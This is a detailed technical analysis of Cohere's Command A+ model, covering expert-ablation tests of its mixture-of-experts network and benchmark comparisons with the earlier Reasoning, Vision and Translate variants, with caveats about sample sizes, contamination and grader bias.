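Without the Arabic group, perplexity on Arabic text rose from 8.2 to 49. English had the worst side effect, at less than a quarter of the damage to Arabic. The team tested on Wikipedia articles it had not used to choose the groups, so the result does not depend on one collection of text.

Salomone and colleagues say they don't know why Arabic is special. They suggest that a router can separate it easily because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, but that can't be the whole explanation. Chinese also has a distinctive script, but switching off the Chinese group did only one and a half times as much damage as the limit set by random groups, and more than half as much damage to English as to Chinese.

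The Spanish result depended on the texts used. On passages from FLoRes-200, a multilingual test set, the Spanish group appeared cleanly separate from other languages. On Wikipedia, switching it off raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, almost exactly a third of the increase for Spanish. The group fails the strict test, which sets the limit at a third of the lower end of the Spanish estimate, 1.23, or 0.41. The Spanish and Arabic groups share two of their 16 experts, but the study did not establish whether those two caused the higher loss on Arabic.

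Whether the damage was confined to mathematics depended on how it was measured. When the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a correct solution they supplied, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics, though the result was too uncertain to pass the strict test. When the model had to solve problems itself, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on the mathematics test and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The fall on MMLU-Pro was far more than a third of the fall in mathematics. The researchers' explanation is that mathematics and general reasoning share some machinery that the model uses only when it works a problem out. This fits the results, but the scores come from only 25 mathematics questions and 80 general ones, each run once, so the 16-point fall in mathematics amounts to four questions.

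Code showed the opposite pattern. Switching off the code experts did not change the score on 60 programming tasks, but it raised the loss on the text of code problems by 1.29 and on mathematics problems by 0.62. The model clearly uses these experts to read code and for mathematics. It is still unclear whether it needs them to write working programs, because 60 tasks are too few to reveal a small effect.

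Switching off the general reasoning group did less damage than the limit set by random groups. The researchers also switched off up to 32 of the experts used most across all the fields, and the MMLU-Pro score fell gradually, by a total of about 11 points. Switching off the 16 mathematics experts caused about the same loss, so how often the router selects an expert is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

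### How far to trust the negative results

The search may have found almost nothing because the method was poor, so the team tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba that also activates eight of 128 experts. Earlier research had found that this model uses different experts for languages and for tasks. The team measured the overlap between sets of heavily used experts, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no experts in common. In Qwen3, the sets for different languages overlapped by 0.60, but those for languages and tasks overlapped by only 0.19. The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40, so its language and task experts were much less separate.

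This comparison is only approximate, because the two models have different numbers of layers and the team used different texts. It also covers only the first step of the method. The Qwen3 figures concern routing, so they show that this step can find structure, but not that switching experts off would confirm it. The team also did not try the method on a model known to have no compartments, which would have shown how often it finds them by mistake.

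The main study used the 4-bit version of Command A+, and rounding the experts' parameters might also have blurred the differences between them. The researchers repeated the tests on the 16-bit version. Again, only Arabic passed the strict test, with a rise in loss of 1.81 instead of 1.80. Most other results changed by a few hundredths at most. Spanish went from barely passing the original test to barely failing it.

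The groups seem to consist of 16 expert numbers, such as 30 and 86, which the team switched off in every layer at once. But experts with the same number in different layers are separate subnetworks, and nothing in the design links them. If the model handles code with expert 12 in one layer and expert 97 in the next, grouping by number could miss that. A search that chose experts separately in each layer might find more compartments, but the paper gives this limitation little attention.

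### Shared machinery

In Command A+, the experts for code also serve mathematics, those for mathematics seem to serve general reasoning, and nearly half of the active parameters serve all of its abilities. On this evidence, the model is not a bundle of the old variants, in which switching off a group of experts should remove one ability and leave the others mostly intact. A developer who wanted a smaller Command A+ without code could not safely make one by deleting the code group.

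Load balancing may be part of the reason. If the load is even, 16 of the 128 experts do an eighth of the experts' work. For those 16 to process only Arabic, at least an eighth of the training text would have to be Arabic. The model covers 48 languages as well as code, so few fields are likely to be that large, and most experts have to process a mixture.

The study can't establish how Cohere trained the model. A network that began as separate specialists could have become mixed in later training, and the Qwen3 results suggest that a network can develop some separation without starting from specialists. The study also did not test image reading, tool use, document retrieval or safety, so it remains unknown whether Command A Vision's ability is held in a separate part of the network. The language tests do not cover translation, because they measured how well the model predicts text in one language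 at a time.

Sharing parameters across fields can help a model when training in one field improves its performance in another, and it can hurt when the fields compete for those parameters. To find out which happened in Command A+, one has to compare its scores with those of the models it replaced, because switching experts off does not show this.

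## Command A Reasoning: gains in reasoning, tool use and coding

Cohere published most of its Command A+ scores alongside scores for Command A Reasoning. Command A+ did better on all of these tests, and on some by a very wide margin. Command A Reasoning had itself replaced two products with one, because it could work with or without reasoning.

### A reasoning model with an off switch

Command A Reasoning shows the developer its working before it answers. In an example from Cohere Labs, the user asks how many r's there are in "strawberry". The model spells out the word, numbers the letters and finds r's in positions 3, 8 and 9. It then recounts them in two other ways before it answers "3". The working takes up more than 200 words, which delays the answer.

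Developers can turn reasoning off so that the model answers directly, as Command A would. They can also set a token budget, the most tokens the model may use for reasoning. Cohere's *Reasoning Capabilities*, a guide for developers, gives 500 tokens as an example. If the model reaches the limit, it stops reasoning and writes its answer, even in the middle of a calculation. This may be why Cohere recommends setting no limit, though it advises developers who want one to leave at least 1,000 tokens for the answer. Command A Reasoning can write 32,000 tokens in total, so the largest budget that follows this advice is 31,000.

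Cohere argued in its launch post, *Command A Reasoning* (2025), that the budget removed the need for separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. It supported this with a test in North on difficult questions that take several searches to answer. The model got more of them right as its budget grew, and even with no reasoning it did better than Command A. For this kind of work, then, a customer could already replace two models with one in August 2025. But Cohere showed this only for its own questions in its own software, and did not publish a wider comparison between Command A and the new model with reasoning off.

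### The claims of August 2025

Cohere launched the model as the best of its class for companies that run AI on their own hardware. It named three rivals, all from the middle of 2025: gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1 0528 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Magistral Medium from the French company Mistral. Cohere reported that Command A Reasoning beat all three on three tests of tool use:

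- BFCL-v3 covers a wide range of tool calls, both single ones and chains in which one call depends on another.
- τ-bench has the model act as a customer service agent for a shop and an airline.
- The third test was Cohere's own translation of τ-bench into Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Spanish and French, averaged with the English original.

Cohere ran every model at its highest reasoning setting. For rival models, it used published scores when it could find them and otherwise ran the tests itself, so the figures came from several testers.

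The company also reported that a system built on the model got the top score on DeepResearch Bench, which grades long research reports. That system split each question among several agents and used Cohere's own search technology, so the score doesn't measure the language model alone.

Cohere also compared the two models in North on 112 workplace questions, which required searching the company's real Slack messages, emails and files. Six people rated each answer, and Command A Reasoning scored higher than Command A in every category.

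These results are now history, and they can't serve as a baseline for Command A+ either. Its launch post doesn't include BFCL-v3, τ-bench or DeepResearch Bench. Cohere instead ran both models on newer or different tests. The percentages in this table are from Cohere, except for the mathematics scores, which VentureBeat took from Cohere's chart:

| Test | Contents | Command A Reasoning | Command A+ | Failures per 100 attempts |
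|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 114 phone-support tasks | 37% | 85% | 63, down to 15 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 tasks in a computer terminal | 3% | 25% | 97, down to 75 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 mathematics questions | 57% | 90% | 43, down to 10 |

### Repairing a customer's phone

τ²-Bench is a successor to τ-bench, mostly the work of researchers at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. In the original test, customers could only talk. As Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, point out, real technical support also depends on what customers do, such as restarting a phone when the agent asks them to. Their Telecom tasks therefore give tools to both sides.

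In a typical task, a customer writes that mobile data has stopped working. The phone may be in airplane mode, and the phone company may also have roaming switched off for that line. The model being tested can look up the account and enable roaming, but it has no access to the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode, then work out from the reply whether something else is wrong. A second language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. In some tasks, its instructions describe a person who knows little about technology.

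At the end, a program checks whether the fault is gone, for example whether the phone is connected. The model gets no credit for a good diagnosis if the phone's data connection still doesn't work.

Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of simple faults and used a program to combine them into 2,285 tasks. They selected 114 with an even spread of problem types and numbers of faults. By Cohere's percentages, Command A Reasoning failed about 72 of those 114 tasks in an average run, and Command A+ failed about 17.

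The older model's 37% was normal for 2025, though it looks poor now. When Barres and colleagues introduced the test in June of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34%, its reasoning model o4-mini 42% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

Barres and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent controlled every tool, including those on the customer's phone. Scores were about 20 points higher than when the agent had to guide a customer, so giving clear instructions and interpreting the replies is a large part of the difficulty. Command A+ may have improved at that, at finding the fault, or at both, but Cohere published only the overall score.

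Some of the remaining failures may not be the model's fault. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16% for the simulated customer, with 6% critical errors. The choice of simulated customer may also affect scores. Cohere followed the original setup, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses an Alibaba model to play the customer. Opper, an online directory of AI models, lists an independent score of 81% for Command A+. The four-point difference from Cohere's own score is small compared with the 48-point gain.

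Cohere's average of 85% also doesn't show how consistent the model is. If every task had an 85% chance of success, the model would solve the same task four times in a row only about half the time. If it instead solved 97 of the 114 tasks every time and never solved the other 17, the average would be the same, but a company would know which calls to pass to a person.

### Working in a terminal

A terminal is a window for controlling a computer by typing commands. Programmers and system administrators use it to install software, run programs and look for faults. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a paper about training models for this work, lists four parts of each Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a sealed-off software environment, a set of automatic tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible.

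Cohere used the older "Hard" selection of 44 tasks and followed the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tasks include "cobol-modernization", "configure-git-webserver", "password-recovery", "install-windows-xp" and "play-zork" (Zork is a 1970s text adventure game). The model reads the state of the terminal, plans and runs commands, then uses the results to plan the next ones, for up to 100 rounds. It passes a task only if every test passes, so a web server that works except for one wrong setting counts as a failure. Each model attempts each task three times.

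Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks, so a score of 3% means between one and two successes per run, and 25% means 11. This eightfold rise removes less than a quarter of the failures. On τ²-Bench Telecom, the score only a little more than doubled, but failures fell by three-quarters. Failures matter more to a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, and Command A+ would still fail three out of four terminal jobs of this difficulty. This is partly because the tasks are hard, as the best score on Artificial Analysis' results page, *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*, is 65.9%.

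The test's format may partly explain the older model's score of 3%. The test uses a harness called Terminus 2, a program that carries commands and results between the model and its tools. Models such as Command A Reasoning learn to call tools through structured requests, but Terminus 2 passes everything through ordinary text messages. Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026), about a later coding model, describes adding plain-text examples to the training data to prepare that model for the harness. Without such preparation, a model could produce the right command but fail to send it properly. Cohere doesn't say whether Command A Reasoning or Command A+ had this preparation.

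The timing also favoured the newer model. Artificial Analysis uses the version of the tasks that was current on 14 August 2025, one week before Cohere released Command A Reasoning. Cohere could hardly have prepared Command A Reasoning for that version, but it had nine months to improve the newer model at this kind of work. That was a legitimate aim, since customers want agents that can use a terminal, but Cohere may have been aiming at something else when it built the model that scored 3%.

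In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom in its main index with newer tests that better separate the strongest models. The old tests are still good enough to show that Command A+ improved on its predecessor.

### Mathematics, instructions and scientific code

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school students. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a program can mark it and a lucky guess is unlikely. Over Cohere's 300 attempts, the rise from 57% to 90% is an increase from 171 correct answers to about 270.

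Command A+ can write up to 64,000 tokens, twice as many as the older model. The higher limit helps most on problems like these, where a long calculation can run out of space before it reaches an answer. Cohere hasn't published how many tokens either model used, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that Command A+ was trained on the questions. The competition took place in February 2025, after the cutoff for Command A Reasoning's general knowledge, which Cohere gives as 1 June 2024. By the time Command A+ came out, the questions and solutions had been public for 15 months, and Cohere's launch post doesn't mention checking whether they were in its training data.

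Cohere also reported gains on the IFBench and SciCode tests. It showed those scores in a chart, and wrote in the text of the launch post only that instruction following and code generation had improved.

IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about an answer's form, such as its formatting or how many times to include something. Cohere ran each of its 294 prompts five times. It used "loose" marking, which Artificial Analysis describes as checking several versions of each answer, for example without its first or last line, so a model that follows the instruction but adds a friendly opening line can still pass. Opper lists an independent score of 74% for Command A+.

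SciCode tests whether a model can write Python programs for scientific problems. It splits 65 problems into 288 smaller steps. Cohere included background notes written by scientists in the prompt for each step, so the test measures the ability to turn known science into code more than knowledge of the science. The model has no terminal, so it can't run its code and fix the errors. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports a score of about 38% for Command A+.

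Gains may be smaller on questions that depend more on knowledge. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The download page for Command A Reasoning lists a score of 66.67%, and Artificial Analysis measured about 76% for Command A+. The test conditions may have differed, so the nine-point gap is approximate.

### Tests inside North

Cohere also compared the two models inside North, where many of its customers would use them. It ran three tests:

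- Agentic question answering: the model answers questions about a company by searching files in cloud storage.
- Data analysis: the model analyses spreadsheets that a user has uploaded.
- Memory: the model uses information that North stored in an earlier session to answer a question in a later one.

Cohere reports memory scores of 39% for Command A Reasoning and 54% for Command A+. For question answering and spreadsheet analysis, it reports only improvements of 20% and 32%, and doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

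The new model's own scores help to show how different. LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, gives Command A+ 65% for question answering. LLM Stats' *Cohere Data Analysis* gives it 45% for spreadsheets. Working backwards from these scores gives two possible starting points for each test:

| Test | Command A+ | Command A Reasoning, if the gain is in points | Command A Reasoning, if the gain is relative |
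|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 65% | 45% | about 54% |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 45% | 13% | about 34% |

If the gain is measured in points, the spreadsheet score more than tripled. If it is a relative gain, the score rose by about 11 points. Either way, Command A+ scored below half on Cohere's own spreadsheet test.

A language model graded all three tests. This is common for answers that a program can't check, but such graders can give higher scores to models from their own family. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models in some of its tests to reduce this bias. Cohere didn't name its grader or give the number of questions, so outsiders can't tell how much chance or the grader's bias affected the results. In this respect the evidence is weaker than in 2025, when Cohere used human raters for its main North comparison and said how many there were.

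Cohere designed Command A+ around North and, in the launch post, presents the results as a reflection of that goal. Cohere said in 2025 that it had also trained the older model, Command A Reasoning, to excel in North, so that model had a similar advantage. But North kept changing, and if the tests used features that Cohere added or altered after August 2025, the older model was using software it hadn't been trained on. Cohere doesn't specify in the launch post which version of North it used or when it wrote the questions.

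So the North results are useful mainly to a company that already runs North and is deciding whether to switch models. They are weak evidence of how the two models would compare in another company's software.

### Why consolidation can't take the credit

Command A+ is better at reasoning and tool use than Command A Reasoning, but the figures don't show that learning to read images or translate more languages improved its reasoning. Command A+ is also larger, newer and built differently. Nine months of progress in training methods would probably have produced a better reasoning model even if Cohere had kept its variants separate.

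Cohere has not published a fair test, which would compare one copy of the Command A+ network trained on everything with another trained only on reasoning and tool use.

Command A+ does far less computation per token than Command A Reasoning, so its gains didn't come from extra computation per token. They could still have come from writing more tokens.

The cause of these gains may not matter much to a customer. Someone who moves from Command A Reasoning to Command A+ gets image input and better reasoning on every test that Cohere reported. The main loss is half of the context window, so a set of contracts that fit into the old model's window may now have to be processed in parts. The launch post includes no test comparing the two models on documents that long.

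### A separate model for code

On 9 June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch of Command A+, Cohere released North Mini Code, a model for programming. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, about an eighth as many as Command A+. Like Command A+, it is a mixture-of-experts model, with 128 experts in most layers and eight active for each token. It accepts only text.

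Cohere has described the training of Command A Reasoning in more detail than that of Command A+. The company first fine-tuned the model on a broad mixture in which code made up 70% of the training tokens. It then trained the model on a smaller set of its best examples, all involving reasoning or tools. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning on tasks that required the model to fix real software or work in a terminal. An attempt earned a reward if it passed automatic tests. Cohere collected more than 70,000 such tasks from about 5,000 software projects for the various stages of training.

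Two of its findings bear on whether one model should do everything. When training wasn't split into separate stages, 20 billion tokens of non-code material often drowned out the 1.5 billion tokens of high-quality code, and the model performed worse. A general model has to manage this kind of competition between fields. But in reinforcement learning, training on software repair and terminal work together gave better results than training on either alone. These tasks have a lot in common, so practice at one may well help with the other. Both findings come from a much smaller model, and Cohere hasn't reported whether they hold for Command A+.

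Three tests allow a comparison between the two models. Raschka lists the coding scores that Cohere published for North Mini Code, and its phone-support score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026). The scores for Command A+ are the independent ones:

| Test | North Mini Code | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 31.1% | about 25% |
| SciCode | 38.2% | about 38% |
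| τ²-Bench Telecom | 37% | 81% |

North Mini Code leads on terminal tasks and ties on scientific code, despite being much smaller. Its six-point lead amounts to fewer than three of the 44 terminal tasks, so chance could account for some of it. Raschka also warns that coding agents' scores depend on the harness and other settings as well as the model. Cohere used the Terminus 2 harness for both models on the terminal test, which removes one of those differences, but it had prepared North Mini Code for that harness.

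Even a tie would be a good result for a model of this size, and it suggests that specializing in one field still helps. North Mini Code is much weaker at phone support, where it scores the same as Command A Reasoning and less than half as high as Command A+. It would be of little use to a company that wants an agent to deal with customers, but a company that mainly wants help with programming could get about the same results from it as from Command A+, with far fewer parameters to hold in memory.

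## Command A Vision: gains in reading images and documents

Command A Reasoning accepts only text, so Cohere compared Command A+ with Command A Vision on image tests. Command A+ scored about 6 to 10 percentage points higher on three tests, all of which require reasoning as well as visual perception. The text of the launch post gives no Command A+ scores for the document-reading tests on which Command A Vision did best.

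### How an image becomes tokens

Inside a language model, each token is a vector, and a picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. Command A Vision does this with two components that Command A lacks. An image encoder, SigLIP2-patch16-512, turns small pieces of the picture into vectors. An adapter then converts those vectors into ones that the language model can process alongside words. The model card from Cohere Labs and a programmers' guide, Hugging Face's *Command A Vision*, give the settings:

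1. The software resizes the image to the nearest supported shape and cuts it into at most 12 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. It adds a thumbnail of the whole image, also 512 by 512, which preserves the overall layout.
2. The encoder divides each tile into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches, each with its own vector.
3. The adapter joins the vectors from each block of two by two patches, which leaves 256 longer vectors per tile.
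4. It then converts each of these to the length that Command A uses for a text token.

The largest image that Cohere Labs recommends is 2,048 by 1,536 pixels. It fills four tiles across and three down, and the thumbnail makes 13:

$$(4 \times 3 + 1) \times 256 = 3{,}328 \text{ tokens}$$

That is about as many tokens as 2,500 words of English, so a scanned page of 500 words would take about five times as many tokens as the same words typed out. Cohere allows 20 images per request, and 20 of this size would fill about half of the 128,000-token context window. The downloadable version has a default context window of 32,000 tokens, which is enough for nine images of this size.

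Large images lose detail because the software shrinks them. In an example from Cohere's guide to image inputs, it reduces an image of 10,000 by 20,000 pixels to 1,024 by 2,048, which makes eight tiles and a thumbnail, or 2,304 tokens. A letter 40 pixels high in the original ends up about 4 pixels high. Cohere's rule of thumb is that if a person has trouble reading the text in an image, the model will too. Developers can also choose "low" detail, which reduces any image to 256 tokens. This is cheaper and faster, but the answers may be worse.

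### Training and early results

Cohere used merging again after adding these components. According to its *Introducing Command A Vision* (2025), the company first trained only the adapter, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. It then trained all three parts together on tasks with images, merged several specialist models to balance the different fields, and finished with reinforcement learning.

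Cohere tested Command A Vision on nine benchmarks. It averaged 83.1%, compared with 78.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and beat all five rivals on six benchmarks. Most of those six involve reading text, documents or charts. On one of them, DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, it scored 95.9%. Its weakest result was 65.3% on MMMU, a test of university subjects, where GPT-4.1 scored 74.8%. Cohere chose the benchmarks itself, and VentureBeat noted that the company didn't mention a comparison with Mistral OCR, a rival product for reading documents.

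Cohere officially supported Command A Vision in only six of Command A's 23 languages: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. In its guide to image inputs, Cohere also warns that performance may vary on images containing non-Latin scripts such as Japanese or Korean.

Cohere wrote at launch that Command A Vision "lets agents see inside the enterprise", but its documentation rules out tool use. The documentation is less explicit about reasoning, but Cohere compared the model only with "non-reasoning models", which implies that it is one. The model could still write out some steps when prompted. Cohere labels its MMMU score "CoT", for chain of thought, meaning that the model wrote out its working before answering.

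### Four tests of Command A+

Cohere reported these scores in the text of the launch post for Command A+:

| Test | Contents | Command A Vision | Command A+ | Errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University questions with images | 65.3% | 75.1% | 35, down to 25 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures and plots | 73.5% | 80.6% | 27, down to 19 |
| CharXiv reasoning | Charts from scientific papers | 46.9% | 52.7% | 53, down to 47 |
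| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU | Not given | 63% | 37 |

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 11,500 questions from 30 subjects. A typical question might show a circuit diagram and offer four values for the current through one resistor. To answer it, a model has to read the diagram, apply the physics and do the calculation. A model could therefore score higher by learning more physics, without getting better at reading diagrams.

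*MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that models given no images still got some MMMU questions right, either because the image was irrelevant or because the model could work out the answer from the options and background knowledge. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options instead of four. It also includes a version of the test in which the question is printed inside the image.

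Command A+ scored 12 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. The launch text doesn't include an MMMU-Pro score for Command A Vision, which would help show whether the ten-point gain on MMMU persists when guessing and shortcuts are harder.

MathVista has 6,141 questions from 28 older datasets and three new ones, according to *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026). The new ones cover puzzle figures, function plots and figures from academic papers, according to *MathVista* (2023). A function question might show a curve and ask where it crosses the horizontal axis.

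High scores on the chart questions in MathVista can be misleading. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who made the CharXiv benchmark, wrote new questions for the charts in 174 of them. One open-weight model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on the new ones. The scores of the commercial models they tested fell much less. The researchers suspected that many open-weight models had trained on data too similar to the test. They didn't test Cohere's models, so their results aren't evidence against Command A+.

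Their replacement, CharXiv, has 2,323 charts from scientific papers in eight subjects, each with one reasoning question written or chosen by a graduate student. The answer may be a label, a short phrase, a number printed on the chart or a number the model has to work out. A question might ask which of five lines falls most steeply between two points, or how far apart two unlabelled bars are. None of the questions require specialist knowledge.

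People scored 80.5% on these questions, almost 28 points higher than Command A+. If Cohere used the public set of 1,000 charts, the new model answered about 58 more questions correctly than the old one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This was the smallest of the three gains, although Cohere singled out CharXiv as an example of a significant boost.

### Better sight or longer reasoning

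Cohere describes Command A+ as its first multimodal reasoning model, meaning that it can reason about images as well as text. It can also write eight times as many tokens as Command A Vision. The gains may therefore come from getting more information out of an image, doing more with the same information, or both. No published test separates the two effects.

The old MMMU score is labeled "CoT" (chain of thought), meaning Command A Vision had already worked through the questions in writing. The ten-point gain therefore doesn't measure the difference between answering at once and reasoning first. It may partly reflect the difference between a model prompted to show its working and one trained to reason at length. Cohere's launch table has no such label for MathVista.

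For CharXiv, Wang and colleagues also wrote four descriptive questions per chart, about things such as its title, axis labels or number of lines. These require little reasoning, so a large gain on them would point to better visual perception. Cohere's launch text gave results only for the reasoning questions.

The descriptive half also matters because reasoning can't reliably make up for a misread chart. Wang and colleagues found that models that reasoned well about charts also described them well, but some models that described charts well reasoned poorly about them. Longer answers tended to hurt the performance of the models that were worst at description, but made no clear difference for most models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

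Command A+ improved most on MMMU, which requires knowledge of university subjects, and least on CharXiv, which requires only the information on the chart. This may mean that the model improved more in knowledge and calculation than in visual perception. The evidence is weak, though, because the tests also differ in difficulty and format, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

A more direct test would be to run Command A+ on the same images with reasoning on and off. Anyone with the hardware could try this, but they would have to check that the setting worked. One user reported on Cohere Labs' download page for the 4-bit version that the model still wrote out its reasoning after they turned it off in vLLM.

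### Documents without a new score

Of the nine tests that Cohere used for Command A Vision in 2025, only MMMU and MathVista have a Command A+ score in the launch text. The other seven include most of what a company would buy the model for:

| Test | Contents | Command A Vision |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 95.9% |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 94.0% |
| ChartQA | Charts | 90.9% |
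| OCRBench | Recognising text in images | 86.9% |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 84.8% |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 82.9% |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 73.6% |

DocVQA left little room for improvement, which may be why Cohere moved to harder tests. The older model still missed about one in six questions on infographics and one in four on everyday scenes, so those tests could have shown either an improvement or a loss.

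Cohere wrote that the new scores reflect "broad gains across document understanding tasks". Chart reading is part of document understanding, but none of the four tests focuses on forms, letters or invoices. A company that already uses Command A Vision to extract figures from scanned forms would therefore have to run both models on its own forms to find out whether Command A+ makes fewer mistakes.

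### The image encoder in Command A+

In its model card for Command A+, Cohere Labs describes the experts, router and attention layers but doesn't name an image encoder. However, the download page for the 4-bit version is tagged "cohere2_vision", the name of the software written for Command A Vision. In vLLM's version of that software, a SigLIP encoder and an adapter process each image and pass the results to whichever language model the settings specify. Command A+ therefore almost certainly uses the same general design, with a mixture-of-experts model in place of Command A.

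The two models share software, but their encoder parameters may differ. Cohere could have reused the encoder from Command A Vision, trained it further or started with a new one. Cohere's documentation lists "N/A" for model dependencies, but this doesn't rule out reuse, because Cohere may not have counted an image encoder as a model it had to list. Researchers could download both models and compare their encoders, but no one seems to have published a comparison.

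Salomone and colleagues used only text in their search for compartments inside Command A+. The design adds to that search because at least the encoder and adapter are separable. A user called coder543 published a converted, text-only version of Command A+, which lacks the ability to read images that Command A Vision contributed to the family.

The encoder and adapter convert an image into a series of vectors, which enter the language model in the same way as the words of the question. The router then chooses experts for each vector. The same network that handles text therefore does the work of comparing two bars or checking an invoice total.

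### Images with tools and in more languages

The four tests measure how well Command A+ answers questions about pictures, which Command A Vision could already do. They don't measure how well it uses images alongside tools, as in the invoice example, although Cohere's documentation lists "complex, multimodal agentic tasks" as the first use for Command A+.

Cohere also says that the model combines image processing with support for 48 languages, but gives no score for the two together. More than a third of those languages normally use a non-Latin script, and Cohere warned that results may vary on such text. The multilingual tests in its launch post cover translation and mathematics, both in text form, so they don't measure how well the model reads text in images, such as a blurred Japanese receipt.

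No one seems to have independently tested either combination. A useful test would give the model scanned documents in several languages and a database to check them against, then count how often the final record was right. Repeating the task with typed text instead of scans would show how many failures came from reading the image.

It is also unclear whether customers can use images in North. According to Cohere's guide to image inputs, they currently cannot. But the guide is undated and its examples still use Command A Vision, so the restriction may have ended with the new model.

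## Command A Translate: wider language coverage and a new separate translator

Translation is the only one of the three variants' abilities for which Cohere has since released a new separate model. Command A+ did about as well as Command A Translate in languages such as French and Japanese, and far better in many that the older model didn't support. Less than four months after launching Command A+, Cohere released a dedicated translator that has the same number of parameters and scored higher.

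### Filtering for difficulty

Command A already translated well enough that most human translations could do little to improve it. Kocmi and colleagues compared human translations of 100,000 randomly sampled documents with Command A's own, and the human version came out better for only 8.2% of them.

Cohere had far more translated documents than it needed for fine-tuning, so most of the work lay in deciding which to discard:

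1. Simple rules removed documents with little real text, such as pages of numbers.
2. A language-identification program checked that each text was in the right language.
3. A quality-estimation model, which scores a translation without a reference version to compare it with, rated each sentence. The team averaged the scores for each document and dropped the lowest quarter of every collection.
4. Another model, Sentinel-src-25, scored how hard each passage would be to translate. The team dropped the easiest quarter of the remaining documents.
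5. Command A translated what was left. The team kept a document only if the human translation scored higher, and if only part of it did, they kept that part.

Of every 1,000 documents that reached the third step, 750 passed it and about 560 also passed the fourth. The fifth step removed most of those. To balance the languages, the team then used more examples for languages in which Command A was weak and fewer for German and Spanish. They also gave priority to the hardest documents.

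The fourth step is difficulty filtering, which Cohere presents as its main innovation. It uses the Sentinel models, which researchers had designed to find harder texts for testing translation systems. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that these models predicted difficulty better than word rarity, grammatical complexity, or general language models asked to judge it. Among the 100,000 documents that Sentinel rated hardest, the human translation beat Command A's in 20.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% in the random sample. Sentinel also rates broken text as difficult, so the filter only works after the earlier steps have cleaned the data.

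The final set had 126,000 documents averaging 951 tokens each, or about 120 million tokens in total, compared with the trillions used to train Command A's base model.

### Training on pairs of translations

Each document supplied a pair: the human translation as the better answer and Command A's as the worse one. Cohere trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For a source document $x$, a human translation $y_h$ and Command A's translation $y_c$, training reduces this loss:

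$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a translation, $\pi_0$ is the probability that Command A gave it, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to Command A. The loss falls as the human translation becomes more likely than it was at the start, which raises the first fraction, and as Command A's old version becomes less likely, which lowers the second.

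Cohere also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on only the human translations. This helped a model with 7 billion parameters but not the full-sized one, so Cohere used only preference training for Command A Translate.

### Results in 2025

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, holds a yearly competition and publishes the test texts. WMT24++ extends the 2024 test with human translations from English into 55 languages and dialects. Kocmi and colleagues scored translations of its texts with xCOMET, a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. For the newer WMT25 texts, they used MetricX, a similar network whose scores are negative and get closer to zero as translations improve.

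| System | WMT24++, 23 languages (xCOMET) | WMT25 (MetricX) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Translation | 84.9 | -5.4 |
| Command A Translate | 83.9 | -6.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.9 | -5.7 |
| Google Translate | 82.6 | -6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5 | -5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 82.3 | -5.7 |
| Command A | 81.6 | Not given |
| DeepL Pro | 81.6 | -7.1 |

On WMT24++, Command A Translate scored 2.3 points above Command A. Kocmi and colleagues consider a 2-point gap large enough for human annotators to notice. They write that the model beat every rival except in Hebrew and Hindi, but by their figures it also trailed slightly in Japanese and Chinese.

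WMT25 is the stricter test because its organisers released it after Cohere had finished training. On it, Command A Translate did worse than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. The change of metric may partly explain this, but the claim that the model outperformed the leading general models depends on the first test.

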